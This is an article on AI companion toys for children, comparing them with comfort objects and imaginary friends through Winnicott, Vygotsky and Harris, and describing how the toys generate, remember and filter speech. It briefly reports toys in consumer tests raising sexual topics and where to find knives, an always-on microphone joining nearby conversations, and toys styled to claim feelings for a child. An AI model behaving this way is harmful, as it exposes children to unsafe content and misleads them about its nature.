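# AI companions for children and the developmental role of imaginary friends

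## Comfort objects, imaginary friends and toys that talk

An AI companion is a conversational system that plays a continuing character and that people use for company. Some are phone apps, and others are built into a teddy bear, a plush rocket or a small robot. Companies market some of these toys for children as young as three. Children had companions long before AI. They slept with a particular blanket, talked to a bear and answered in its voice, or asked for a chair for a friend nobody else could see. Psychologists have studied these habits for decades and mostly regard them as an ordinary part of growing up. Toys that produce their own sentences are much newer, and research on them has only begun.

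### Companions without a voice of their own

A comfort object is a soft item, such as a blanket, that a child uses to calm down, typically at bedtime or in a strange place. The habit is most common among toddlers and pre-school children, though many people keep the object much longer. It also varies with upbringing. A 1976 study by Michael Hong and Brenda Townes found that about half of American children and about a fifth of Korean children were attached to a blanket or something similar. One explanation is that infants who spend most of the day in close contact with their mothers have less need for a substitute.

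In 1953, the English paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott called the blanket or bear to which a young child becomes attached a "transitional object". The term reflects his theory that the child treats the object as neither simply part of the self nor simply part of the outside world. Winnicott saw this pattern begin between about four and twelve months. For example, a baby might settle only with one grubby rag and protest when a parent washes it. Researchers who want to measure calming without adopting Winnicott's theory tend to use the term "comfort objects".

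An imaginary companion is a character that a child invents and treats as a friend over time. Majors and Baines (2017), in *Children’s play with their imaginary companions*, cite a definition from the 1930s under which the child plays with the character or talks about it for several months or more. Some companions are invisible friends, and a child may ask a parent to lay a place at the table for one. Others are personified objects, which are dolls or soft toys that the child gives a lasting personality and a voice. A toy bear is a personified object if it hates carrots and tells everyone so through its owner, but not if the child only carries it around.

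Personified objects belong mostly to the pre-school years, and by age six or seven invisible friends are more common. Some children still have imaginary companions at ten. According to research reviewed by Majors and Baines, pre-school children tend to look after a personified object, such as a teddy bear, but treat an invisible friend as an equal. Both are pretend play, in which a child acts as if something were true while knowing that it isn't. The same bear can be a comfort object at night and a personified object in the morning.

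### How an AI toy produces a reply

An AI toy is a physical toy whose speech comes from a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Toy companies publish little about their designs, so the clearest descriptions come from research prototypes. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that 76 children aged seven to nine used to set up talking versions of toys they already owned. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes the design of a companion toy that runs without an internet connection. Commercial toys work in much the same way, but usually do the heavy computing on a company's servers.

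*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of controlling a talking toy's microphone, which testers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, encountered. With one toy, the child holds down a button while speaking. Another wakes at a set word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the speaker stops. A third records all the time, and startled the testers by joining a conversation nearby. The microphone in Curio's toy Gabbo is off while the toy speaks, so a child can't interrupt it, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*, a 2026 WIRED article.

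Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. The language model responds to this text and can't check it against what the child meant, so transcription mistakes affect everything that follows. *AI Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, 2026) found that the toys tested had trouble with different speech patterns.

The language model receives much more text than the child's sentence. The text opens with a character description written in advance; a sample in Gupta and Hsu's paper begins "You are Hanna, an AI companion to a child". It also includes rules of conduct and the last few exchanges. In the tool that Xiao and colleagues built, the children supplied the description themselves by answering questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?" In a shop-bought toy, the company normally supplies it.

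That description can also determine how the toy talks about itself. In a relational style, the AI talks like a friend, expressing feelings in the first person and making promises such as "I am here for you". In a transparent style, it is supportive but says that it is a machine without feelings. The choice matters because children readily anthropomorphise, attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to things that are not human.

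A language model does not by itself carry anything over from one conversation to the next, so memory requires a separate system. Gupta and Hsu describe one in detail. Their program converts each of the child's remarks into a list of numbers, with similar lists for remarks that have similar meanings. It compares the new list with those of stored memories and picks the closest matches, discarding any that fall below a fixed level of similarity. It then adds the remaining memories to the text given to the language model, along with the child's name, age, gender and a short sketch of personality. When the child has been quiet for a while, the model reviews the whole session, extracts new facts and merges them with the old ones.

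The program also forgets. It gives each memory a retention score

R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the number of days since the program last used the memory, and S is its strength, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every use. Two days after its last use, a memory with a strength of 1 scores about 0.14, while one that the program has retrieved five times scores about 0.72. Below a set threshold the program deletes it. So a dog that the child mentions every evening stays in the store, and a dentist's appointment that came up once soon drops out. From the child's side this can look a good deal like a friend who remembers what matters. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, a 2026 paper on early childhood, treats this impression of continuity as one of the things that set AI companions apart from earlier media.

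The model now composes a reply with some randomness, which is why Murray and colleagues got different answers when they repeated a question. Xiao and colleagues point out that, even with a character description, a model may add traits that nobody specified or drop ones that the child expects it to keep.

Content filters are meant to block unsuitable material, and may check both what the child said and what the toy is about to say. Makers arrange them differently. Curio told CapRadio, for its *study warns ai toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), that it limits the scope of conversation, applies filters and refusals at several points, and monitors the toys in use. It said it developed this system with about 2,000 families over two years. This is the company's own account, and it includes no failure rate.

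Last, a synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. All of this has to happen quickly, because people answering each other in English take about a quarter of a second on average. On the cheap hardware that Gupta and Hsu used, the language model needed about two seconds just to begin its answer, even with a prompt under roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and adding more remembered information to the prompt slows the reply.

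Companies with access to a commercial model can skip most of the engineering. In 2026, PIRG's testers used three ready-made platforms to build chatbots that simulated a talking teddy bear, and each build took less than 15 minutes, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*.

### From recorded lines to generated speech

Mattel's Chatty Cathy, a doll from around 1960, played one of eleven recorded phrases when a child pulled a string, regardless of what the child had just said. Later toys added contingent responses, which depend on what the child has just said or done.

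Hello Barbie, which Mattel launched in 2015, gave contingent responses by selecting from recorded lines. The child held down the doll's belt buckle and spoke. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server, where software analysed it and searched a database for the most relevant line. Xiao and colleagues report that the database held more than 8,000 lines. The system could also store details from a conversation and mention them weeks later, so toys could remember conversations before they used language models. Mattel withdrew the doll after a public backlash over hacking and privacy.

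Writers produced all of Hello Barbie's lines, so staff at Mattel could have read every one before the doll went on sale. Newer toys that use language models can answer questions their makers never thought of, in words no one has checked, which makes them better at conversation but harder to vouch for. Their makers can write the character description, add filters and test samples of the output, but they can't review everything the toy will say.

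### The products and the size of the market

Curio, an American company, sells three soft toys named Gabbo, Grem and Grok. Miko makes small robots, and FoloToy, whose toys ship from China, makes talking plush animals, including a bear named Kumma. BubblePal, from the Chinese firm Haivivi, is a small device that clips onto a soft toy the child already has, so an old comfort object can start talking. PIRG's 2025 report gives the most detail on three of these products.

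| Toy | Form | Marketed ages | Price in 2025 | What PIRG could learn about the language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Curio; unrelated to xAI's model of that name) | Stuffed rocket with a removable speaker | 3–12 | $99 | Privacy terms list OpenAI and Perplexity AI as possible recipients of children's data |
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Teddy bear with a speaker inside | None given | $99 | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; buyers can choose another |
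| Miko 3 (Miko) | Wheeled robot with a face on a screen | 5–10 | $199 | Not stated on the packaging or product page |

Companies keep releasing new AI toys. PIRG's tests for the 2026 holiday season included the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, but OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that the first products would not be aimed at children under 13.

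Older children and teenagers more often encounter AI companions on a screen. Character.AI and Replika are well-known apps made for conversation with a continuing character. Young people also use general chatbots for company. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 paper, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI among the systems available to them.

It is hard to say how many AI toys children have. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports an estimate that 22 million "AI-integrated" toys were sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them educational. Although it appeared in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, the piece is a news article, and its link for the figure leads to SNS Insider, a market-research firm. "AI-integrated" may well include toys with no language model, so the 22 million is best read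 as a loose commercial estimate for a broad category. For comparison, Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 robots, according to WIRED, and Murray and colleagues count over 1,500 AI toy companies in China. Even 22 million is small beside the 3 billion or so toys and games that Americans buy each year.

Interest is well above that share. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), a survey of American parents, found that nearly half had bought an AI toy or considered buying one, but combining the two makes the figure a poor measure of ownership.

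### What changes when the companion has lines of its own

A silent companion says only what the child makes it say. If a toy bear is afraid of thunder, the child decided that and can make it brave again. A toy with a language model comes with a name, manner and opinions that the child didn't invent, and it replies when the child talks to it. The two toys differ in the authorship of play, meaning whether the child, the product or both decide what a companion says, wants and does. Whether this difference matters depends on what the silent companion was doing for the child. Parents in Majors and Baines's survey mentioned fantasy play, company, coping with events and feelings, and trying out behaviour and roles. Research on comfort objects and imaginary companions suggests five main functions.

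The most familiar role of a comfort object is to ease separation. A blanket helps a child through the night or the first week at nursery, when a parent is elsewhere, because it is soft, familiar and present. A talking toy could soothe more actively, but it could also lose its internet connection during the night.

Companions may also give children practice at working out what others think, want and know, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. A child who decides that her toy bear doesn't know where the biscuits are has to keep what the bear knows separate from what she knows. With an AI toy, she has to make sense of replies she did not plan, but the toy also does some of the inventing for her.

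Children also rehearse feelings with a companion. A child may give a teddy bear a pretend injection before getting a real one, or blame the bear for a broken cup. Some of this talk is close to private speech, which children address to themselves to guide what they do, and it doesn't need a listener. An AI toy responds to it with advice and often stores a transcript.

A teddy bear also gives a child control over a relationship. The child decides who speaks, who is cross and when they make up, which is more power than a small child has over anyone else in the house. Imaginary friends can be rude or disobedient, but the child makes them that way. A talking toy comes with rules and habits that the child did not choose and may be unable to change.

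The last function of comfort objects and imaginary friends is to be outgrown. Children let go of them, usually without ceremony, and no one loses money when they do. A company that sells a subscription for a talking toy earns more the longer a child keeps using the toy. Miko sells a subscription at $14.99 a month, and by late 2025 Curio and FoloToy were preparing subscriptions of their own.

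## What theories of play imply for a companion with its own voice

Psychologists explain children's silent companions in several ways, and giving the companion a voice matters more under some explanations than others. Winnicott thought of the blanket or bear as a halfway stage between a baby's private world and the world everyone shares. Followers of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky see talking with an invented friend as a stage in conversation becoming thought. Paul Harris, a developmental psychologist, thinks the child is imagining what the world is like for somebody else. All three accounts predate AI toys, so applying them to these toys takes some inference.

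### Winnicott's seven qualities

Winnicott's *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (1953) grew out of a talk to British psychoanalysts and relied mostly on what parents and patients had told him. One boy, Y, adopted the end of a blanket at five or six months and tickled his nose with a bit of wool that stuck out. He named it "Baa". When given Baa, he would suck it, calm down and, near bedtime, fall asleep within minutes. Y's older brother had a toy rabbit from the age of one until he was five or six, but Winnicott did not count it as a transitional object, because it never mattered more to the boy than his mother did.

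Winnicott listed seven special qualities in an infant's relationship with such an object. The right-hand column below applies each quality, by inference, to a toy with a language model.

| Quality in Winnicott's list | Likely effect of a generated voice |
|---|---|
| The infant assumes rights over the object and adults agree, though the infant gives up a little of its sense of total control from the start | Weakens it: the maker has a say too, through the character description, filters and updates |
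| The infant cuddles it, and also loves it excitedly and mutilates it | Weakens it slightly: a speaker and battery make rough treatment expensive |
| It must never change unless the infant changes it | Weakens it: replies vary from night to night, and the maker can replace the model |
| It must survive love, hate and aggression | Depends on what the toy says when a child attacks it |
| It must seem to have some vitality or reality of its own, for example through warmth, movement or texture | Adds to it, perhaps too much |
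| Adults see it as coming from outside, but for the baby it comes neither from outside nor from within | Weakens it: a reply the child did not plan makes the outside source harder to overlook |
| Over the years it loses its meaning, and the child neither forgets it nor mourns it | Depends on the maker, who can end the service early or keep giving the child reasons to stay |

The rule against change is the strictest of these. Winnicott wrote that parents let the blanket get dirty and smelly because washing it breaks the continuity of the baby's experience and may destroy the object's value. A device that clips onto an old bear and makes it talk is a much bigger change than a wash. If the child begged for the device, one could argue that she made the change herself, which Winnicott's text doesn't rule out.

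The list applies only partly to a talking toy sold for three-year-olds, because Winnicott was writing about infants and such a toy will rarely be a child's first object. His subject was the baby's first possession, and the area of experience between what the baby imagines and what is really there. He cautioned that he was "not referring exactly to the little child's Teddy Bear". But he thought the original object could remain necessary for years at bedtime or in lonely moments. His theory therefore applies most directly to an AI toy that replaces an object the child already depends on, or that speaks through it.

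### From illusion to disillusionment

The list rests on a theory of how babies come to accept that the world exists apart from them. Winnicott argued that a "good enough mother" (who need not be the baby's own mother) at first meets the baby's needs almost exactly. Milk arrives just when the baby is ready to imagine it, so the baby has the illusion of having created it. She then adapts less and less as the baby becomes better able to cope. The baby finds out that frustration doesn't last, and learns to fill the gap by remembering and fantasising. This gradual disillusionment makes other people and things real, "that is to say hated as well as loved". The blanket helps during this change. The baby can grab it, suck it and drop it, but can't make it appear by wishing.

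Winnicott, writing about mothers and babies, warned against care that fits the baby's needs too closely for too long. Exact adaptation "resembles magic", he wrote, and an object that behaves perfectly "becomes no better than an hallucination". If the point carries over to older children, a toy that is always available and always pleased would give a child less practice with disappointment. Actual AI toys do disappoint children when they mishear or lose their connection, but nobody times those failures to what the child can bear, whereas the mother in Winnicott's account does.

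Adults keep to an unspoken agreement never to ask the baby about the transitional object, "Did you conceive of this or was it presented to you from without?" In *The Use of an Object* (1969), Winnicott shortened the question to "did you create that or did you find it?" By then he described it as a paradox that adults have to accept, in which the baby creates an object that was already there. Caldwell, in *A Discussion of Three Versions of Donald Winnicott's ‘Transitional Objects’*, traces the "Transitional Objects" paper through twenty years of revision and finds "paradox" only in the last version.

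Both speaking styles available to makers might break the agreement. A toy in the relational style tells a child that it loves her, and so presents itself as a being with its own mind. A toy in the transparent style tells her that the voice comes from a machine, whereas a silent bear leaves the matter open. It is still unclear how a toy should answer a child who asks whether it is alive. Winnicott wanted adults not to raise the question, but a four-year-old who raises it herself presumably wants to know.

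In healthy development the object then fades. According to Winnicott, it loses its meaning because the experience the child had with it spreads to play, art, religion and the rest of culture. This can take a long time. Angus, who was eleven, told Winnicott that he had given a purple rabbit with red eyes to his brother "because it was naughty". The rabbit used to fall off the chest of drawers, and Angus saw this as misbehaviour. "It still visits me," he said. A talking rabbit with a memory might have kept bringing up old conversations after he had lost interest, or stopped talking overnight if its maker closed. Both differ from the slow fading Winnicott described, but he made no comparison showing that slow fading is better for a child than a sudden stop.

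### Being alone and being angry

A soft toy can also keep a child company without doing anything. Winnicott argued in "The Capacity to Be Alone" (1958, reprinted in *The Maturational Processes and the Facilitating Environment*, 1965) that children learn to enjoy solitude by first being alone while someone reliable is there. That person has to be "present without making demands". The baby can then drift, with nothing to react to, until it has an impulse that feels like its own. He feared the alternative, "a false life built on reactions to external stimuli". He allowed that a cot, a pram or the general atmosphere of the room might stand in for the mother for a time, so a soft toy presumably can too.

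A toy can respond to what a child says and still leave her alone in Winnicott's sense, as long as it stays quiet until she speaks. A toy that fills a pause with a quiz gives her something to react to. The toy that startled PIRG's testers by joining a nearby conversation intruded on adults in much the same way. A button the child has to hold down looks better by this standard than an always-on microphone, whatever the maker's reason for choosing it. Winnicott drew these ideas from clinical work and from watching mothers with babies, and he did not measure how much quiet a child needs or what happens to one who gets too little.

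*The Use of an Object* deals with aggression. Winnicott developed its argument from treating severely disturbed patients, then applied it to babies in five steps. The baby first relates to an object that is partly a product of the baby's mind, then begins to find the object in the world instead of placing it there. Next the baby destroys the object, at least in fantasy, and the object survives. Finally the baby can use the object, which means getting something from it that the baby did not put there. By survival, Winnicott meant above all that the object does "not retaliate". He imagined the baby then telling it: "Hullo object!" "I destroyed you." "I love you."

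A child can bite a stuffed bear and throw it across the room, and it will be the same bear at bedtime. She may not learn much from its survival, because the bear couldn't retaliate. Winnicott's main examples of survival were mothers and analysts, who could retaliate but held back. An AI toy is closer to them in one respect. It can produce a hurt or angry reply, so a calm one might mean something to her.

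But the toy can also get this wrong, and children do sometimes attack AI toys. Winnicott noted how easy it is for a mother "to react moralistically when her baby bites". A toy that tells an angry child it feels sad does something similar. Even a sympathetic explanation could backfire. Winnicott wrote that analysts under attack feel like interpreting, and that the patient may take the interpretation for self-defence. On this reading, a toy should say little when a child shouts at it and carry on afterwards as the same character. This stretches a theory about patients and babies a long way, and Winnicott didn't test it even for them.

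### Conversation that turns inward

The review *Inner Speech* credits Jean Piaget with first describing children's private speech in the 1920s. He took it as a sign that children couldn't yet adapt what they said to a listener. Vygotsky thought it was useful to the child. In his view, people first use words to direct one another, and children later use the same words to direct themselves, at first aloud and eventually in silence. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* describes these words as "turned back on the self". Vygotsky noticed that children talked to themselves more when something went wrong. One child who wanted a blue pencil talked himself into wetting a red one so that it would darken and pass for blue.

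Charles Fernyhough, a psychologist at Durham University, argues that if inner speech develops from conversation, it should keep more than one point of view. Rivera Valdez and López Cortés (2024), in *The Interfunctional Relationship Between Theory of Mind and Private Speech*, illustrate his theory with the thought "I love tacos, but my mother says they are not that good." Even if the thought shrinks to a few words, it still contains two people's opinions. Fernyhough argues that children can pass false-belief tasks because they can hold two viewpoints at once. In a typical task, a character puts a ball in one box and leaves, and someone else moves it to another. To pass, the child has to say that the character will look in the first box.

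On this account, invented companions are a by-product of children internalising conversation, some of which still has a second speaker with a name. The evidence is suggestive. Fernyhough, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Imaginary Companions, Inner Speech, and Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, cite an earlier finding that children with imaginary companions were ahead of other children in internalising private speech. They also surveyed 1,472 adults, 41% of whom remembered a childhood companion. Those who had one only in childhood averaged 24.9 for inner speech that resembles a conversation, against 23.7 for people who never had one. The team describe such differences as small and say the results neither confirm nor disconfirm the theory. They recruited through a newspaper and a book festival, and more than 80% of respondents had degrees, so the sample probably leaned towards imaginative readers.

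Rivera Valdez and López Cortés tested the link with theory of mind more directly, in 86 preschoolers in Mexico. They recorded the children's speech and gave them false-belief tasks. Scores on the tasks did not correlate with how far the children's private speech had turned inward, but children who muttered or whispered more did better on a planning puzzle. The researchers concluded that their measure of private speech tracks how children regulate what they do, rather than how well they coordinate different viewpoints. Their findings support Vygotsky's idea better than Fernyhough's addition to it.

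Their rules for sorting speech also show how a reply could change what a child is doing. They counted talk to imaginary characters as private speech, and a remark as social if it came less than two seconds after another person had spoken. Under these rules, a girl who tells her silent bear not to worry is talking to herself. If the bear has just spoken and a researcher counts it as a person, the same words are social speech. Nobody knows whether they would affect her thinking in the same way.

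If Vygotsky was right, a toy that responds to what a child says or does could add something valuable. *Private speech*, a comparison of children with a language model, restates his view that children take in language from solving problems with a more capable partner. An AI toy might be such a partner. But the partner has to hand over the task at some point, and difficulty seems to trigger private speech. A toy that solved every problem immediately would remove many of a child's occasions to talk herself through one.

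Losing the invented companion might matter less. If companions are a by-product, a child could stop inventing them and still internalize conversations with parents, friends and perhaps toys. The by-product theory therefore gives the least reason to worry about a toy bear with its own voice, provided that the child still gets time to talk to herself.

### Imagining another mind

In *Children's Imagination*, Harris starts from pretence rather than speech and describes three kinds of role play. A child may pretend to be a dog, give a doll a personality or invent an invisible creature. He thinks the mental act is the same in all three: "to imagine the world from the perspective of that other being". Toddlers at first mostly feed and wash the doll, and later they give it plans and opinions. On this account, a child who keeps an imaginary companion for months is doing what any child does with a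 doll for five minutes.

According to simulation theory, we understand others by imagining ourselves in their situation. This gives a clear reason to worry about talking toys, because a child has to imagine herself in her bear's situation to speak for it, but can skip that step if the toy speaks for itself.

*A Cognitive Theory of Pretense* calls the debate between simulation theory and "theory-theory" one of the most heated in the field. Supporters of theory-theory hold that children understand people by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. If they are right, a surprising reply from a companion might be as useful to a child as one the child invents, because it gives the child something to explain. But a language model may or may not be a good example for learning about minds.

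Harris distinguishes between two uses of the imagination. Sometimes children are "in the driver's seat", as when they invent a friend. At other times a parent, teacher or book supplies the material, as with the Tooth Fairy. A toy that voices a bear's thoughts moves the child's play some way from the first kind towards the second. Harris still sees value in the second kind, because children have to build a picture of whatever they hear about, and they often work it into their own games later.

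Simulation theory's claim about invented friends remains unsettled. Harris calls the evidence that children with imaginary companions are better at thinking about mental states "tantalizing rather than completely solid". He also describes a 2018 experiment by Thalia Goldstein and Matthew Lerner in which adults led four- and five-year-olds in pretend play, block building or story time for eight hours over eight weeks. The pretend-play group did no better than the others on theory of mind. If eight hours of guided pretending produced no measurable gain, the effect of losing some pretend play to a talking toy may also be hard to detect.

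### A bear that is afraid of the dark

The three theories are easier to compare using a single scene. Suppose a four-year-old girl is in bed with the light off and says that Bear is afraid of the dark.

A child with a silent toy bear speaks for both of them. She makes Bear whisper that something is behind the door. She tells Bear it's only a dressing gown, lets Bear doubt this, and gets up to check. She may well be the one who is frightened, but by playing both parts she can be frightened and brave at the same time, without having to say which she is. She probably comforts Bear with words her parents have used to comfort her.

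An invisible friend works in nearly the same way, except that the girl has nothing to hold and must also decide where the friend is hiding. She may not feel that she is deciding. In the survey by Fernyhough and colleagues, 38% of the adults who had ever had an imaginary friend said that it sometimes acted of its own accord. Such a friend might refuse to be comforted. The refusal still comes from the girl's imagination, so she can supply the friend's turn without feeling in control of it.

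An AI toy comes with its own character, which may well be cheerful and brave, even when a girl says that Bear is scared. Its possible replies range from comforting her to playing along. A comforting toy tells her that there is nothing to be afraid of and offers a breathing exercise. This treats the fear as hers again, after she had given it to the bear, although it sounds kind and many parents would say the same. A toy that plays along accepts that Bear is scared and asks her what might be out there. When she explains about the dressing gown, it asks, still as Bear, what happens if the dressing gown moves.

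| Who decides | Silent bear | Invisible friend | Comforting AI toy | AI toy that plays along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the companion is afraid | Girl | Girl | Girl, but the toy drops the idea | Girl |
| What it is afraid of | Girl | Girl | Nobody | Girl, because the toy asks |
| What would help | Girl | Girl | Toy | Girl |
| Whether the help works | Girl | Girl, though the friend may seem to decide | Toy | Toy |

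Winnicott's theory counts against the comforting toy, because treating the fear as the girl's and not the bear's is close to asking the question he forbids. On Vygotsky's theory the toy may still be useful, since she could say its calming words to herself another night. Harris's account favours the toy that plays along, because she has to work out what would convince a nervous bear and then answer an objection she had not thought of. The scene and the replies are invented, so they show where the theories disagree but not which toy would help her sleep.

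Even a well-designed toy could move from one column to the other, because a language model doesn't always stay in its assigned character.

### Whether a talking object can be transitional

A critic of AI toys could argue that a talking toy cannot be a transitional object. Such an object works only if nobody has to decide whether the child made it or found it. When a toy says something the child didn't plan, its words plainly come from somewhere else, which settles the question.

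Winnicott's own list complicates this. The object must seem "to have texture, or to do something that seems to show it has vitality", and the infant gives up some control from the start. He counted a word or a tune among the things that can become vitally important to a baby at bedtime, so he had no objection to sound. He also remarked that sometimes "there is no transitional object except the mother herself", and mothers talk. But this remark is weaker support than it seems, because in his table of cases he entered "Mother" for Y's brother and described him as "mother-fixated", and he presented that boy's history as a distortion of the usual pattern.

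The critic has a stronger basis in Winnicott's remark that the transitional object is never "outside control as the real mother is". A blanket's warmth or texture makes it seem alive without contradicting the baby. But if a child says her bear is scared and the bear says it isn't, the toy has overruled her. The text therefore supports an objection to a voice the child can't steer or silence, but not a ban on all voices. That objection would rule out a toy that corrects her story and allow one that repeats a lullaby. Experiments can't settle this dispute over how to read Winnicott, though they can show whether a toy calms children.

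Defenders of AI toys can also point out that children play very well with people who answer back. Harris describes a study in which Arietta Slade filmed children aged 20 to 28 months. Their pretend play was longer and more sophisticated when their mothers were available to play than when the mothers were in the room but talking to the experimenter. It improved most when the mother joined in the pretending instead of commenting on it. In later research, preschool teachers enriched children's role play by suggesting themes and providing props, but there was little sign that the benefit lasted after the teachers stopped.

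This reply rests on good evidence that a partner's responses needn't spoil pretend play, at least when the partner is a person. But it answers a slightly different objection, because the evidence doesn't show that a play partner can serve the same purpose as a blanket. A toy that works from a transcript also can't see what a child is doing with her toys, as the mothers in Slade's study could. And a child with a talkative brother still has her silent bear at night, so the comparison fits better if the AI toy is added to the bear than if it replaces it.

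The most practical reply is that a company could build a toy that leaves the child room to invent. It could accept whatever she says about the character, hand decisions back to her, tolerate long pauses, and let her switch off the voice and speak for the bear herself. None of the three theories rules this out. A tester could easily check parts of it by recording a play session and counting how many new ideas came from the child and how many from the toy. The critic can answer that the maker still decides how much room the child has and can change this in an update. That is true, but it changes the objection from one about the toy's speech to one about who controls the product.

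How much a loss of authorship would harm a child depends on how much pretend play she needs, which the evidence hasn't settled. A 2013 review by Angeline Lillard and five colleagues found no good support for strong claims that pretend play is uniquely important to development. In *Running on Empty?*, Harris and Jalloul (2013) replied that pretend play might be essential in small amounts but make no difference beyond them, a threshold the studies could have missed. They gave the example of a car, which goes as fast on a quarter of a tank as on a full one, so a researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that fuel doesn't matter.

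Small amounts of pretend play seem easy to come by. Harris and Jalloul cite research on Yucatec Maya families, in which adults and older children almost never support a toddler's pretending. The children pretend anyway, and by ages six to eight they spend more than 10% of their time doing so. If the threshold idea is right, an AI toy that takes over some of the bear's lines should do little harm to a child who also plays with friends, sticks and boxes. It would be more worrying for a child who almost never made up the other side herself.

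## Interviews and long-term studies of children with imaginary companions

A talking toy can displace an imaginary companion only if the child would otherwise have had one, and most children do at some point. In *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children*, Taylor, Carlson and colleagues (2004) studied 100 American children at age three or four and again three years later, and found that 65% had had an imaginary companion by the age of seven. According to a University of Washington news release about the study, *Imaginary friends most kids have one or more* (2004), 28% of the preschoolers and 31% of the school-age children had a companion when the researchers asked. Stephanie Carlson, one of the lead researchers, said this went against theories of middle childhood such as Freud's and Piaget's.

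### How researchers find and count companions

Most studies use some version of the same interview. The researcher explains that some friends are real, like the children at school, and others are make-believe, then asks whether the child has a pretend friend. A child who says yes describes the friend's name, age and looks, and perhaps where it sleeps. Parents answer separately, and researchers may later check with them that the "pretend friend" isn't a classmate. In the 2004 study, a doll or stuffed animal counted as an imaginary companion only if the child mentioned something psychological about it, such as "She is nice to me".

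Parents do not know about many imaginary companions. In the same study, 27% of the children described a friend their parents did not know about. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014), in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, interviewed 159 British five-year-olds, of whom 68 described a companion. Mothers confirmed only 34 of these. The other 34 children said that nobody else knew about the friend, and often that it was a secret. Some may have made up a friend on the spot to please the interviewer, but the main results were the same when the team used only the companions that mothers had confirmed.

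Estimates also depend on whether toys count and how often a child plays with the companion. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, report that the 65% falls to 37% without toys. Severson and Woodard (2018), in *Imagining Others' Minds*, cite a study in which about half of three- and four-year-olds said they had an invisible friend, but the figure for companions was only 28% when the researchers counted just the children who played with theirs often.

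| What researchers counted | Share of children | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Any companion, at any time up to age seven | 65% | Taylor, Carlson and colleagues |
| Invisible friends only, at any time up to age seven | 37% | Taylor and Mottweiler |
| Any companion that a five-year-old described | 43% | Davis and colleagues |
| The same, with the mother's confirmation | 21% | Davis and colleagues |
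| Invisible friends at age nine | About 33% | Severson and Woodard |
| Invisible friends at age twelve | 9% | Severson and Woodard |

For a company deciding what a talking bear might replace, the relevant figure is the share of children who currently speak for a particular toy. Among the preschoolers in the 2004 study, it was probably around 15%, since 28% had a companion and about half of those companions were toys. The 65% figure is much higher because it also includes children who had a companion briefly at three and others who had an invisible friend but never gave a toy a personality.

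### Inviting the companion to the laboratory

Early researchers mostly asked parents about imaginary companions, or asked adults to remember their own. *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993) examined whether four-year-olds would talk about theirs to a stranger. The study compared 12 children who had an imaginary companion with 15 who didn't. Children in the first group described their companion, and the others described a real friend. Each child then used a toy Snoopy telephone to invite the companion or friend to the laboratory.

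Children with imaginary companions took easily to the pretend play. One child's companion arrived with an imaginary father, who took the only spare chair, so the companion sat on the child's lap. Another companion needed eight minutes to cross town. Two companions, both called Nutsy, had already arrived on the roof of the car. In the comparison group, many children said at first that nobody had answered or that the friend was busy, and two refused to pretend at all. Judges who watched the videos scored the children's involvement from 1 to 3. The average was 2.67 for children with companions and 1.8 for those without.

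To test whether it is easier to pretend that a friend is present when the friend is imaginary, the team asked five more children with companions to telephone a real friend instead. They scored about as high as the children who had telephoned their companions, which suggests that the difference comes from the child rather than from the kind of friend, though five is a very small group.

About seven months later, the team again interviewed 12 children with companions, nine of them from the original group, and 14 from the comparison group. Seven of the 12 still played with the same companion, and nine of the 14 still played with the same real friend. Children who described the same friend again repeated an average of 2.4 of five details for a companion and 2.1 for a real friend. In the second descriptions, purple hair had become white, and one companion's age had changed from thirteen to one.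 A companion can evidently last even when its details change, so the elaborate memory systems in some AI toys may be unnecessary.

On the second visit, the children played with plain blocks and small figures. Of the 12 children with companions, 10 made up a story, compared with 4 of the 13 without. Most of the others stacked the blocks and knocked them down. When the experimenter then produced a magic wand, five children in each group used it to pretend. The researchers suspected that children without companions need a more suggestive toy before they start pretending. Talking toys are among the most suggestive, so the children who invent least may benefit most from them, though this is a guess based on a few children's play with a wand.

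### Knowing that the friend is pretend

Many of the four-year-olds with imaginary companions told the experimenter that she could see and touch the companion too. Children in the comparison group said the same of real friends who weren't there and whom they'd had to be coaxed into imagining. Four of the 12 children with companions also remarked, unprompted, that the friend was only pretend. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the children weren't confused but were playing along with an adult who had started the game. The two groups did equally well at telling a real cookie from a pretend one and at judging whether pictured events could really happen.

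Taylor and Mottweiler reviewed interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends and found no sign of confusion in 83 of them. One child seemed to think the friend was real, and two were unclear. When asked how they had met the friend, children gave answers like "I just made him up in my head."

The interview may overstate how clearly children understand that their companions are pretend, because it introduces the subject as "pretend friends". A child who believed her companion was real might well answer no and be left out of the count. One five-year-old said no, then added that she only had her house ghost, George, who turned out to be pretend. Even so, the interview would have to have missed many children who believed their companions were real to overturn the result of 83 out of 86.

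This evidence is reassuring about silent companions, but it applies poorly to AI toys. A child who invents a friend knows where its words come from because she makes them up. An AI toy's voice is real, so even a child who is good at telling pretence from reality still has to work out whether there is anyone behind it.

### Companions that misbehave

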